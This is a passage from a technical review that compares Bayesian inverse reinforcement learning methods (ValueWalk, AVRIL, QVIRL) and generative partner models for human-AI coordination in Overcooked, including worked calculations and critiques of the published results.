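ValueWalk samples action values and computes rewards from them. If an action is worth 5, the best action in the next state is worth 4 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. The action values give the likelihood and the rewards give the prior, so no step requires planning. Because the prior is defined over rewards, the density over action values also needs a correction factor, the determinant of the matrix that converts one into the other. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving this factor out made little difference in practice. The calculation is easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use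 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior to propose distant but still plausible samples.

Successive samples are correlated, so the fair measure of speed is the time per effective sample, which is the time needed to get as much information as one independent draw gives. The table shows this time in seconds for three gridworlds.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
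|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times faster than PolicyWalk. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo accounts for a factor of about 13, and sampling action values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. A thousand effective samples would take 13 minutes with ValueWalk and almost three days with PolicyWalk.

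On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two methods' reward samples. In that grid, an expert walks around a harmful cell to a goal that ends the episode. The goal's reward is probably positive, but it could be slightly negative if the other rewards are too, since the expert might be heading there just to stop losing points. The rewards are therefore correlated, some of them tightly, and several have skewed distributions. A product of normal distributions can't represent correlation or skew.

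### AVRIL and its single estimate of the action values

Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning), replaces sampling with one round of training. A network gives each reward a normal distribution q with its own mean and variance. A second network produces a single set of action values, Q_θ. The two train together to maximise

Σ log softmax(β Q_θ) − KL(q‖prior) + λ Σ log q( Q_θ(s, a) − γ Q_θ(s′, a′) ).

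The first term is larger when the action values predict the person's choices better, and the second keeps the reward distribution near the prior. In the third term, the expression in brackets is the reward that the action values imply for an observed move from (s, a) to (s′, a′). This term is large when q gives the implied reward a high density, and λ sets how strongly the two networks are made to agree.

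Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that AVRIL's approach is theoretically suspect, since each reward function has its own action values and one set can't reflect a distribution of rewards. They accept this for the sake of speed. AVRIL trains in minutes and needs no simulator, which matters for medical records, their main application. It predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics as well as or better than the competing methods. But hospital data contain no true reward to check the inferred rewards against, and a method can predict actions well even when its estimates of reward uncertainty are wrong.

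The objective itself gives a reason for concern. Suppose a reward has prior variance v, and the implied reward equals the mean of q. The terms that involve the variance σ² of q are then

½(1 − λ) log σ² − σ²/(2v),

which reach their maximum at σ² = (1 − λ)v. The amount of data doesn't appear in this formula, so the width of the distribution depends on λ and hardly at all on the evidence. At λ = 1 or above, the variance collapses to zero. (If the implied reward differs from the mean, the variance grows to cover the gap.)

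The formula assumes one λ term for every KL term. If the reward depends only on the state and each state has five actions, an implementation could have five λ terms for each KL term, and the variance would then collapse at λ = 0.2. Bajgar and colleagues saw a very similar collapse in a later test on a grid of nine states. At λ = 0.1, the distribution was essentially the prior. At λ = 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states, although it should have been between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states.

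### QVIRL and its joint distribution over action values

That later test comes from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, Reinforcement Learning Conference, August 2026), which introduces a method called QVIRL. QVIRL combines ValueWalk's change of variables with variational inference. It fits a joint normal distribution to the action values and derives the reward distribution from it.

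A network gives each state-action pair a mean and standard deviation for its value, and an embedding, a short list of numbers (four in these experiments). The closer two pairs' embeddings are, the more strongly their values are correlated. Correlations matter because adding the same amount to every action value in a state changes none of the person's choices, so an observer can be sure of the differences between those values but unsure of their overall level. They also matter because the Bellman equation links the value of an action to the values in the states it leads to.

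The Bellman equation contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several normal variables isn't normal. QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 method, which takes the variables two at a time and replaces each maximum with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. For two independent action values with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. If their correlation is 0.9, the mean is 0.18 and the variance 0.97. A simpler option is to use the distribution of the action with the highest mean, which would give mean 0 and variance 1 in both cases. Bajgar and colleagues found that this also works well in most problems. With either approximation, each reward is a sum of jointly normal terms, so it is also normal, and its KL divergence from a normal prior has an exact formula.

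The other difficulty is averaging the softmax probabilities over uncertain action values. For two actions, QVIRL uses

P(A) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βm / √(1 + 0.304 β² s²))),

where m is the mean of the difference between the two values and s² is its variance. Suppose β = 2, m = 1 and each value has variance 1. Independent values give s² = 2 and a probability of 0.75 for the better action. With a correlation of 0.9, s² is 0.2 and the probability is 0.86, close to the 0.88 that would apply without any uncertainty. An observer who ignored the correlation would therefore expect too many mistakes.

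QVIRL's training objective resembles the ELBO, except that it averages the probability of each action over q before taking the logarithm, whereas the ELBO averages the log-probability. This removes much of the penalty for staying uncertain. Suppose the commuter takes each of her two routes on 50 mornings out of 100, with β = 1 and an independent standard normal prior on each reward. Under the exact posterior, the standard deviation of the difference in rewards falls from 1.41 to about 0.2, because her choices show that she is nearly indifferent. Under QVIRL's objective, the best q is the prior itself, because it already predicts each route with probability one half and its KL divergence from itself is zero.

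Bajgar and colleagues also tried estimating the average by sampling, but this made training slower and less stable. The difference from the ELBO probably matters little for short records with few repeated choices. With long records, it could leave QVIRL's estimates of preferences uncertain even when there is enough evidence to determine them.

### The test on 100 random gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL and AVRIL with ValueWalk on 100 random grids of 64 states. They drew each state's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and made some states terminal, including those with the highest rewards. A simulated expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of at most five steps each, so they covered at most 25 states. ValueWalk drew 5,000 samples from each posterior.

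| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside 90% credible intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside 90% credible intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Wasserstein distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Total variation distance from ValueWalk's predicted actions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
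| True return, policy for the average reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| True return, risk-averse policy | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |

(A 90% credible interval contains 90% of the posterior probability. The Wasserstein distance is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Returns are on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100. The risk-averse policy maximises the average return over the worst 10% of rewards.)

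The same group developed QVIRL and ValueWalk and ran this comparison, and no independent test seems to exist. The group did help AVRIL by adapting it to use the known transitions and by choosing λ on ten separate gridworlds to bring its rewards as close as possible to ValueWalk's.

QVIRL's coverage of 90% is weak evidence that it learns from the demonstrations. All three methods used the prior that had generated the rewards, so ignoring the demonstrations and reporting the prior would also have covered 90% of the true rewards. The average log density under the prior would have been −2.52, only slightly worse than the −2.44 for QVIRL and −2.43 for ValueWalk, because 25 actions reveal little about 64 rewards. The coverage does show that QVIRL avoids false confidence when the prior is correct. Its closeness to ValueWalk and the return of 70.8 are stronger evidence that it learns from the demonstrations.

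AVRIL did much worse than the prior on both measures, so its reward distribution was worse than no inference at all. Its return was also low, at −22.2, but Bajgar and colleagues derived each policy from the inferred rewards, whereas AVRIL normally chooses actions using its action values, which it trains to imitate the expert. The low return is therefore stronger evidence against AVRIL's rewards than against AVRIL as an imitation method.

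The gap between the variational methods is narrower when they predict what a person will do. QVIRL's total variation distance from ValueWalk is 0.21, which means that their probabilities for some set of actions can differ by 21 percentage points. This error is substantial and only a little below AVRIL's 0.25. The intervals can still cover the expert's action probabilities well because they are wide when the record is short.

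### Missing correlations or a single set of action values?

Unlike QVIRL, AVRIL treats rewards as independent and ties them to a single set of action values. Either difference could make it overconfident. Neither comparison by Bajgar and colleagues changes only one of them, but small examples can separate their effects.

To check the assumption that rewards are independent in the posterior, suppose the rewards of two routes have independent standard normal priors, and the observed behaviour acts as a measurement of their difference with a noise variance of 0.1. The observer learns the difference well but not the overall level, so the two rewards have a correlation of 0.91 in the exact posterior.

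| | Standard deviation of each reward | Standard deviation of the difference | Coverage of a 90% interval for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.72 | 0.31 | 90% |
| Best independent approximation | 0.30 | 0.43 | 51% |

The independent approximation understates the uncertainty in each reward and overstates the uncertainty in their difference, which determines the person's choices. Its coverage happens to be close to AVRIL's 52%. Since this example involves no planning and no single estimate of the action values, independence alone can cause errors of that size.

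Using a single set of action values causes a different error. If the Bellman equation held exactly, one set of action values would imply one reward function, and the variance would be zero. AVRIL has some variance only because the constraint is soft, which is why its width depends so strongly on λ. Independence can't explain that dependence, because an independent approximation fitted with the ordinary ELBO has no λ to adjust and has a definite width that narrows as evidence accumulates. With the same demonstrations, AVRIL's variance falls from that of the prior at λ = 0.1 to almost zero at λ = 0.5, which points to the single estimate as the larger problem. Bajgar and colleagues reach the same conclusion in both papers. The evidence doesn't show how much of the remaining error would disappear if AVRIL also modelled correlations between rewards.

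Dropping the correlations from QVIRL would be harmful in another way. Suppose one state leads to another, each has one action, γ = 0.9, and the two rewards have independent standard normal priors. The first action value includes 0.9 times the second, so the values are correlated even before any behaviour is observed. The best distribution with independent action values gives the first reward a variance of 1.45 and the second a variance of 0.55, though both should be 1. Much like mean-field over the states of a policy, this approximation ignores dependencies that the decision problem creates. Running QVIRL on the gridworlds with only the correlations removed would show how much they matter there.

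### Larger environments and choosing what to ask

ValueWalk becomes slow when a network has to represent the action values. On three standard control tasks, it took 2 to 19 hours to train, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. ValueWalk did, however, match the expert with fewer demonstrations. Except on Atari games, QVIRL took 2 to 15 minutes per run on a single processor core. It reached expert-level returns with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn (a method that learns one set of action values) in a highway driving task and in Lunar Lander, where an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The other methods caught up with more demonstrations.

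QVIRL can also learn from raw images. With 20 demonstrations of each Atari game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn. Its average log-likelihoods for the expert's actions in new games were −2.1 and −5.2, by far the best of the four methods. But if these are averages per action, a uniform guess over the six actions in each game would score better, at −1.8, so QVIRL played well in these games without predicting the expert well. The larger environments also have no reference posterior, so the good calibration in the gridworlds may not carry over to them.

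An observer can use a reward posterior for active learning, choosing the starting state of the next demonstration to learn as much as possible. In the gridworlds, QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk over 30 requests, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. This fits the formula for AVRIL's variance, which doesn't shrink with more data. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an overlapping group of researchers, had already rejected AVRIL for active learning because its uncertainty estimates were unreliable. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL did much better with chosen requests than with random ones, but Bajgar and colleagues had no other Bayesian method to compare it with.

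### The policies that a reward posterior implies

A posterior over action values is also a posterior over policies, because each set of action values determines one softmax policy. An observer who averages over this posterior learns from a person's past actions and can come to predict their habits. If rewards can depend on actions, any policy π that gives every action nonzero probability is the softmax policy for some reward function. Setting Q⋆(s, a) = log π(a | s)/β and applying the Bellman equation gives a reward function under which Boltzmann rationality predicts exactly π.

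In this model, every habit has a reward that explains it perfectly. The observer can't explain the habit any other way, because the likelihood treats each action as an independent draw once the action values are fixed. A repeated mistake can therefore only be evidence about those values.

For the commuter, this affects the inferred reward much more than the prediction. In the map example, four slow mornings left the observer 99.4% sure that she prefers A under Boltzmann rationality, but only 24% sure under the policy distribution. Yet the predicted chances that she takes route A on the fifth morning are 0.88 and 0.94, so the observer expects the slow route under both models. An assistant choosing a route for her would take A under Boltzmann rationality and B under the policy distribution.

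The gridworld calibration results depend on a simulated expert who makes independent mistakes at a known rate, so they measure the error of the approximation separately from any error in the model of behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues also tested QVIRL with the wrong value of β, which sets how rational the expert is assumed to be. With few demonstrations, QVIRL predicted the expert's best actions more accurately when it assumed a less rational expert than the true one, and in general a slight underestimate of β was safer than an overestimate. They didn't report whether the credible intervals kept their coverage or simulate an expert with habits.

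These posteriors also assume that the reward is fixed and only the observer is uncertain. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that are themselves random, such as when gripping a fragile object the same way leads to different outcomes. More data should narrow a posterior over a fixed reward but not remove real variation in the reward. The softmax likelihood can't capture such variation because it depends only on expected returns. Wu and colleagues instead compare the expert's and learner's full return distributions.

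QVIRL's change of variables works because the softmax likelihood depends on the reward only through Q⋆, which the method already has. The Boltzmann policy distribution would allow for habits, but its likelihood is an average over policies and includes the normaliser Z(R), and neither follows directly from the optimal action values. Sampling Q⋆ would still avoid planning, but each proposed reward would need its own estimate of that average.

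## Partner models learned from simulated populations and human play

The normaliser Z(R) is a problem only for an observer who defines the distribution over policies by a formula. Several recent systems for human–AI teamwork instead learn the distribution from recorded games played by simulated players, people or both, using a neural network that generates new players like them. These systems are built to train a good teammate, so the tests mostly measure team scores, and none of the systems below infers a person's reward.

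### A latent space of strategies

The network is usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads a trajectory τ and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of a latent vector z. The decoder receives a z drawn from that distribution, together with the player's situation, and outputs a probability for each next action. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

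E_q[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, hₜ) ] − κ KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) ),

where q(z | τ) is the encoder's distribution and hₜ is what the decoder knows at step t. At κ = 1 this is the ELBO, with the same two terms as in Laidlaw and Dragan's mean-field inference. After training, a programmer can draw a new z from N(0, I) and use the decoder alone as a new player.

The encoder is amortised because one network handles every trajectory. It is also mean-field because it gives each entry of z its own independent normal distribution. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write out this form in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. The independence is again between entries of z, not between states.

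Laidlaw and Dragan's policy network minimises KL(q‖p), so it can leave out a habit with little penalty. A VAE maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the recordings, which roughly means minimising KL(p‖q) with the recorded population as p. Its objective therefore penalises the decoder heavily for leaving out a recorded strategy. The objective contains no reward, so a strategy's frequency depends only on who made the recordings.

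Programmers often set κ below 1. The best unrestricted q is then proportional to p(z) p(τ | z)^(1/κ), so κ = 0.05 gives each action the weight of 20 identical observations. Where the evidence outweighs the prior, the standard deviations are about 4.5 times too small. A narrower distribution over z may help the decoder, but it no longer estimates the posterior.

### GAMMA and its simulated partners

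Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, use a VAE to supply training partners for Overcooked. Their method, GAMMA, starts from an existing population of simulated players, and they tried three kinds:

- Fictitious co-play (FCP) trains eight agents with copies of themselves and keeps three checkpoints of each, which gives 24 partners of varied skill.
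- Maximum entropy population (MEP) adds a training bonus for diversity across the population.
- CoMeDi trains agents to score badly with one another, so that they adopt incompatible conventions, and includes a safeguard against deliberate sabotage.

Liang and colleagues paired the members of each population evenly and recorded 100,000 games. They trained a VAE with a 16-dimensional latent vector z on these games, then used PPO to train a "cooperator", the agent that will play with people. In every episode, the cooperator plays with a new partner generated from a newly sampled z. The decoder also receives the partner's history, so a generated partner can have a memory, unlike a policy that depends only on the state.

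The latent vector evidently holds more than the identity of a policy. Identifying both players in a game between members of a 24-policy population takes at most log 576, or 6.4 nats, but for nearly all their models, Liang and colleagues aimed for an average KL divergence of 32 between the encoder's output and the prior. The excess must be either detail about the particular stretch of play (such as which onion the player fetched) or a mismatch between the encoded games and the prior. A mismatch would be a problem for generating partners, because a z drawn from the prior could fall in a region where the decoder was not trained.

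The VAE can interpolate between recorded strategies, and in Liang and colleagues' plots its samples cover more of the latent space than the original agents do. But a point halfway between two conventions may not correspond to anything a person would do. The VAE also can't produce a strategy far from everything in the population. In a kitchen called Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup, the CoMeDi agents never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the partners GAMMA generated from them.

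### Steering the partners towards people

A small set of human games can shift the generated partners towards human play. Liang and colleagues encode these games, average the encodings to get z̄, and draw partners from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I). They also fine-tune the VAE on the same games.

This shifts the centre of the distribution without changing its shape. If half the people lie near −2 along one latent direction and half near +2, their mean is 0 and the steered distribution is the same as the original in that direction. Only fine-tuning can then adjust for the two groups, and it can go wrong with so few games. In an early round of trials, a cooperator scored 104 with people in Multi-strategy Counter when only the decoder had been fine-tuned, and 34 when both networks had been. A stronger KL penalty later removed most of this difference.

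In the main study, 80 people recruited online played 60-second games with nine cooperators. The table shows the average scores. "Direct" cooperators trained with the original agents or with a behaviour-cloning model, and "VAE" cooperators trained with partners generated by a VAE fitted to the same data.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, VAE | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, VAE |
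|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP population and human games, steered | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

The VAE helped most with the weakest population, FCP. The gain wasn't significant with MEP in Counter Circuit, and the VAE scored lower with human games in Multi-strategy Counter, though not significantly. A few dozen games may be too few to train a VAE from scratch.

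The steered version had the highest score in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that it beat the strongest competing methods by 60% and 43%, but the leads calculated from the scores in their table are 20% and 9%, and the second isn't significant. Adding human games raised the scores by 12% and 5% over the unsteered MEP version, but they report no significance test for that comparison. Most of the steered version's performance evidently came from simulated play, and the human games made a smaller and less certain contribution.

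People's scores also rose over the session as they learned the game, and about half described themselves as Overcooked novices. A model that gives each person one fixed policy would not account for this improvement.

### Inferring a partner's strategy during play

GAMMA's cooperator doesn't compute a posterior over z. Its recurrent network can adapt to a partner, but it isn't explicitly trained to represent the partner's strategy. Liang and colleagues tried giving the cooperator z as an input, using the encoder to supply it during play. The cooperator learned faster at first and then got worse, which they attribute to overfitting to the encoder.

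TALENTS, which Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, introduced, infers the strategy in a different way. A fuller account by the same group, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), gives the details:

1. Train a VAE with eight latent numbers on games between simulated players. The encoder reads 50 steps and the decoder predicts the next 50 actions.
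2. Group the encoded games into clusters with k-means, and choose the number of clusters for which games are closest to their own cluster relative to the others. One kitchen had 11 clusters.
3. Train a cooperator with partners generated from each cluster. The cooperator knows which cluster its partner comes from, and each cluster raises or lowers the probabilities of particular actions.
4. With a new partner, start with equal weight on all K clusters and update the weights after every action.

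The update in the last step, known as fixed-share, is

w̃_c ∝ w_c p(a | z_c, s)^η, and then w_c ← (1 − δ) w̃_c + δ/K,

where p(a | z_c, s) is the probability that the decoder gives to the partner's action if the partner belongs to cluster c. The first part moves weight to clusters that predicted the action well. The second returns a share δ of the weight to all clusters equally, so none is ever ruled out. The cooperator acts as if the partner belonged to the cluster with the highest weight.

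The group does not use the encoder here because a new partner, especially a person, may play differently from the training games, and the encoder's output is then unreliable. They dropped amortised inference at the step where Laidlaw and Dragan's transformer did best, but that transformer had to predict the next action, while this encoder has to place the whole strategy in a latent space.

With η = 1 and δ equal to the chance that a partner picks a new strategy at any step, the update would be exact Bayesian inference over the clusters. The published settings are η = 0.2 and δ = 0.4, so each action counts as a fifth of an observation, and δ implies a new strategy every 2.5 steps, or four times a second. Suppose there are 11 clusters, and the partner keeps taking actions to which one cluster gives probability 0.8 and the other ten each give 0.1. With the published settings, the weight of the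 right cluster settles at 0.20 and each of the others at 0.08. Exact Bayesian inference, assuming one strategy change per four-minute game, would give the right cluster a weight above 0.999.

The low weights let the cooperator adapt quickly if the partner switches to another cluster's strategy. The new cluster ranks first after two actions, whereas the exact observer would need five. But two atypical actions from a partner who hasn't switched would also mislead the cooperator. The cautious settings may still be sensible if the decoder's probabilities are poor for unfamiliar people.

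The group tested switching by replacing the partner halfway through a game of 2,400 steps. TALENTS adapted, while a version without the sharing step kept its belief about the first partner and scored lower in the second half. That version can need another 1,200 steps to outweigh the evidence from the first 1,200. The commuter who switches routes after four mornings causes the same problem for a model with one fixed policy.

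The fuller paper also claims that with an unfamiliar partner, the cooperator does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy from training. The mathematical guarantee behind this claim is weaker. If δ is well chosen, it limits how much worse the clusters' weighted predictions can be than those of the best sequence of clusters. It doesn't limit the loss in team score, because a small prediction error can still lead to an action that greatly lowers the score.

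### People, and the Forced Coordination kitchen

Both papers report the same trial, in which 119 people each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens. Their partners were TALENTS, GAMMA and a plain best response (a cooperator trained directly with the simulated population). Team scores were significantly higher with TALENTS than with either alternative. People also rated TALENTS higher than the plain best response for fluency and trust. None of the cooperators had trained on human games, so simulated play alone can produce a useful set of strategies.

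The results with simulated partners were much weaker in Forced Coordination:

| Population used in training | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three populations (Li and colleagues) | 28.3 | 41.1 | 69.7 |
| FCP (fuller paper) | 34.4 | 38.4 | 56.1 |
| MEP (fuller paper) | 36.5 | 31.9 | 50.4 |
| Behaviour preferences (fuller paper) | 56.6 | 47.5 | 78.5 |

The plain best response had the highest average in every row, although with MEP its lead over TALENTS was within the margin of error. Li and colleagues suggest that preparing for many kinds of partner helps less in this kitchen because it requires a strict division of labour. The fuller paper adds that some generated partners are incompetent. In Forced Coordination, if a partner never passes an onion, the score is zero whatever the cooperator does, so the cooperator learns nothing from the episode. The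 training schedule makes this worse by choosing low-scoring partners more often.

A prior with broad coverage can therefore be harmful when it gives a lot of weight to useless policies. The factor exp(βJ) in the Boltzmann policy distribution is meant to prevent this, but a VAE has no equivalent. The human trial used three kitchens, including Forced Coordination, but the main result pools them, so it doesn't show whether people had the same difficulty.

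E3T, a simpler method that needs neither a population nor a latent space of strategies, also came fairly close to TALENTS. It trains a cooperator with a partner that mixes the cooperator's own policy with random actions, and learns to predict the partner's next action. In the fuller paper's preliminary comparison, E3T scored 549 on average, compared with 606 for TALENTS and 374 for GAMMA.

### Partners who are out of sight

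The systems described so far assume that the cooperator can see the whole kitchen. Yang, Jeong and colleagues study the case where each player sees only nearby cells. Their method, PIP, addresses two problems that this limited view causes.

If a VAE's encoder receives only one player's view, two different strategies can produce the same visible record, so their encodings overlap. PIP first trains a "teacher" VAE on everything either player can see. It then trains a "student" VAE on one player's view, with a penalty of KL(teacher‖student) between their posteriors. The student's decoder generates the training partners.

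The second problem arises during play, when the partner leaves the cooperator's view. Two additional networks estimate where the partner is and separately predict their next few actions and longer-term tendencies. The networks learn from the partner's true positions and later actions, which a simulator can record but a robot in a real kitchen often couldn't.

In an open kitchen, GAMMA scored 163. Adding only the new VAE raised this to 182, adding only the estimates of the partner raised it to 183, and adding both raised it to 249. In Forced Coordination, PIP scored 25.4 and the next-best method scored 24.0, a difference much smaller than PIP's standard error of 8.9. In a trial with 66 people, PIP scored higher than GAMMA and GOAT (which searches the latent space for challenging partners), and people ranked it first most often.

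Yang, Jeong and colleagues also test the latent space directly. They check whether encodings of the same policy's games lie close together, and whether the encoded games cover the prior from which partners are drawn. The student did better than an ordinary VAE on both tests. Better coverage of the prior makes it less likely that the decoder receives a z unlike any from training. Neither test checks whether the encoder's standard deviations are the right size, and both use simulated players.

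One test of whether the cooperator uses its estimates of the partner compared it with a copy in which those estimates were set to zero. The two chose similar actions while the partner was in view and differed more after the partner left. The difference shrank again when the partner had been gone for a long time, as expected if old information gradually loses its value.

### Moving to a new kitchen

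PIP needs a new population, VAE and cooperator for every kitchen. CECP, the method in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trains both the partners and the cooperator across a large set of randomly generated kitchens. The cooperator also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on its partner's actions.

When independently trained agents played together in the five standard kitchens, CECP scored higher on average than methods trained separately in each kitchen, even though it had never trained in any of them. In 100 other unseen kitchens, the methods trained in a single kitchen failed almost completely. CECP also had the highest average score in a trial with 73 people in two of the standard kitchens.

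CECP did better with people than CoMeDi, although its partners were less diverse by the paper's measure. That measure is how much one action reveals, on average, about which agent took it, and it was 0.30 for CECP's partners and 0.43 for CoMeDi's. This comparison can't isolate the effect of diversity, because CECP also trained in many more kitchens.

A simple classifier could tell from the cooperator's internal summary whether a simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. When the classifier was applied to games with people, the players it classed as "late" reported the most Overcooked experience on average. But the summary mainly captures broad skill level. In the commuter example, it would reveal that she is a poor navigator but not which wrong route she takes.

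### Starting from near-optimal play

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, combine simulated play with human data more directly. They train a network through self-play in randomly generated kitchens until it plays nearly optimally, then train the same network to imitate people. They reason that human play is usually closer to optimal than to random, so the network only has to learn from the human data how people fall short of optimal play.

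The starting weights act as a prior because limited further training leaves the network close to them. However, the method produces a single policy, without a distribution around it. It makes better use of scarce data than ordinary behaviour cloning but, like behaviour cloning, it averages over people and can't recognise a particular person's habit.

They tested it on a simulated human fitted partly to real play, using one game in each of 20 kitchens for training. In five test kitchens, behaviour cloning from random weights never delivered a soup. Starting from near-optimal weights brought the team's reward much closer to that of the simulated human, yet the two models had almost the same cross-entropy. A model can predict well by overestimating "wait", which makes up about 55% of the simulated human's actions, and still be unable to cook, as with "stay" in Laidlaw and Dragan's tests. Cooperators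 trained with the improved model also had the highest scores in most test kitchens, sometimes by a small margin. The paper leaves a test with real people to future work.

### Three sources of a prior

| | Reward formula | Simulated population | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games needed | None | None | About 12 to 40 per kitchen in these studies |
| Also needed | Reward, simulator, β and base measure | Reward, simulator and a set of trained agents | Nothing further to fit the model |
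| Human errors covered | All in principle, but costly ones get little weight | Errors of half-trained agents or agents with altered rewards | Those of the recorded people |
| Use in a new kitchen | Same formula, but the network must train again | New population, unless the agents trained across kitchens | Usually new recordings |

A simulated population still depends on a reward, because its agents learn by maximising one, but it weights policies differently. Under the formula, a policy's weight depends on its return and the base measure, whereas in a population it depends on how many training runs happened to find that policy and how many checkpoints the programmer kept. If five of eight runs settle on the same convention, the VAE learns a distribution in which five eighths of skilled players use it. This is another version of the duplicates problem, and diversity bonuses such as MEP's only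 partly address it.

A half-trained agent also makes different errors from a person. The agent may wander or put an onion back for no reason, while a person may play competently but pause for most of the game or always use the far pot. Recordings of human play contain these human habits, but only those of the people recorded. In the GAMMA trial, neither source was consistently better. Training directly with the MEP population scored higher than training with a model of human play in Counter Circuit (76.2 to 53.5), but lower in Multi-strategy Counter (64.0 to 85.3). None of these trials with people included the Boltzmann policy distribution, so they don't show how it would compare.

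### Cooperation scores and reward inference

Good cooperation scores do not show that a posterior over policies is accurate, or that anyone could infer rewards from it. TALENTS acts only on the cluster with the most weight, so it would behave identically whether that weight were 0.20 or 0.999. People can also narrow the score gap between two agents by doing more of the work when paired with the weaker one, which is why Liang and colleagues collected ratings as well as scores. A better test would measure how well calibrated the posterior's predictions are on recorded human games.

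Inferring a person's reward requires a distribution p(z | R) for each reward R they might have. In the FCP and MEP populations, every agent trains for the same soup reward, so differences in z reflect convention, skill and chance. Under a model learned from these populations, a person's z is therefore not evidence for one reward over another.

The behaviour-preference population used for TALENTS comes closer to what an observer would need. Its 24 agents have different known rewards, such as a bonus of 20 or a penalty of 30 for washing a plate. An observer could label each cluster with the rewards of its agents and use the labels to infer a new partner's likely preferences. However, someone who never washes plates because they haven't noticed the sink would probably match the agents with the penalty. The observer would then conclude that this person dislikes washing up, the same mistake as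 deciding that a habitual taxi-rider likes taxis. To avoid this mistake, the population would also have to include agents that want clean plates but fail to wash them, in realistic proportions for each reward.
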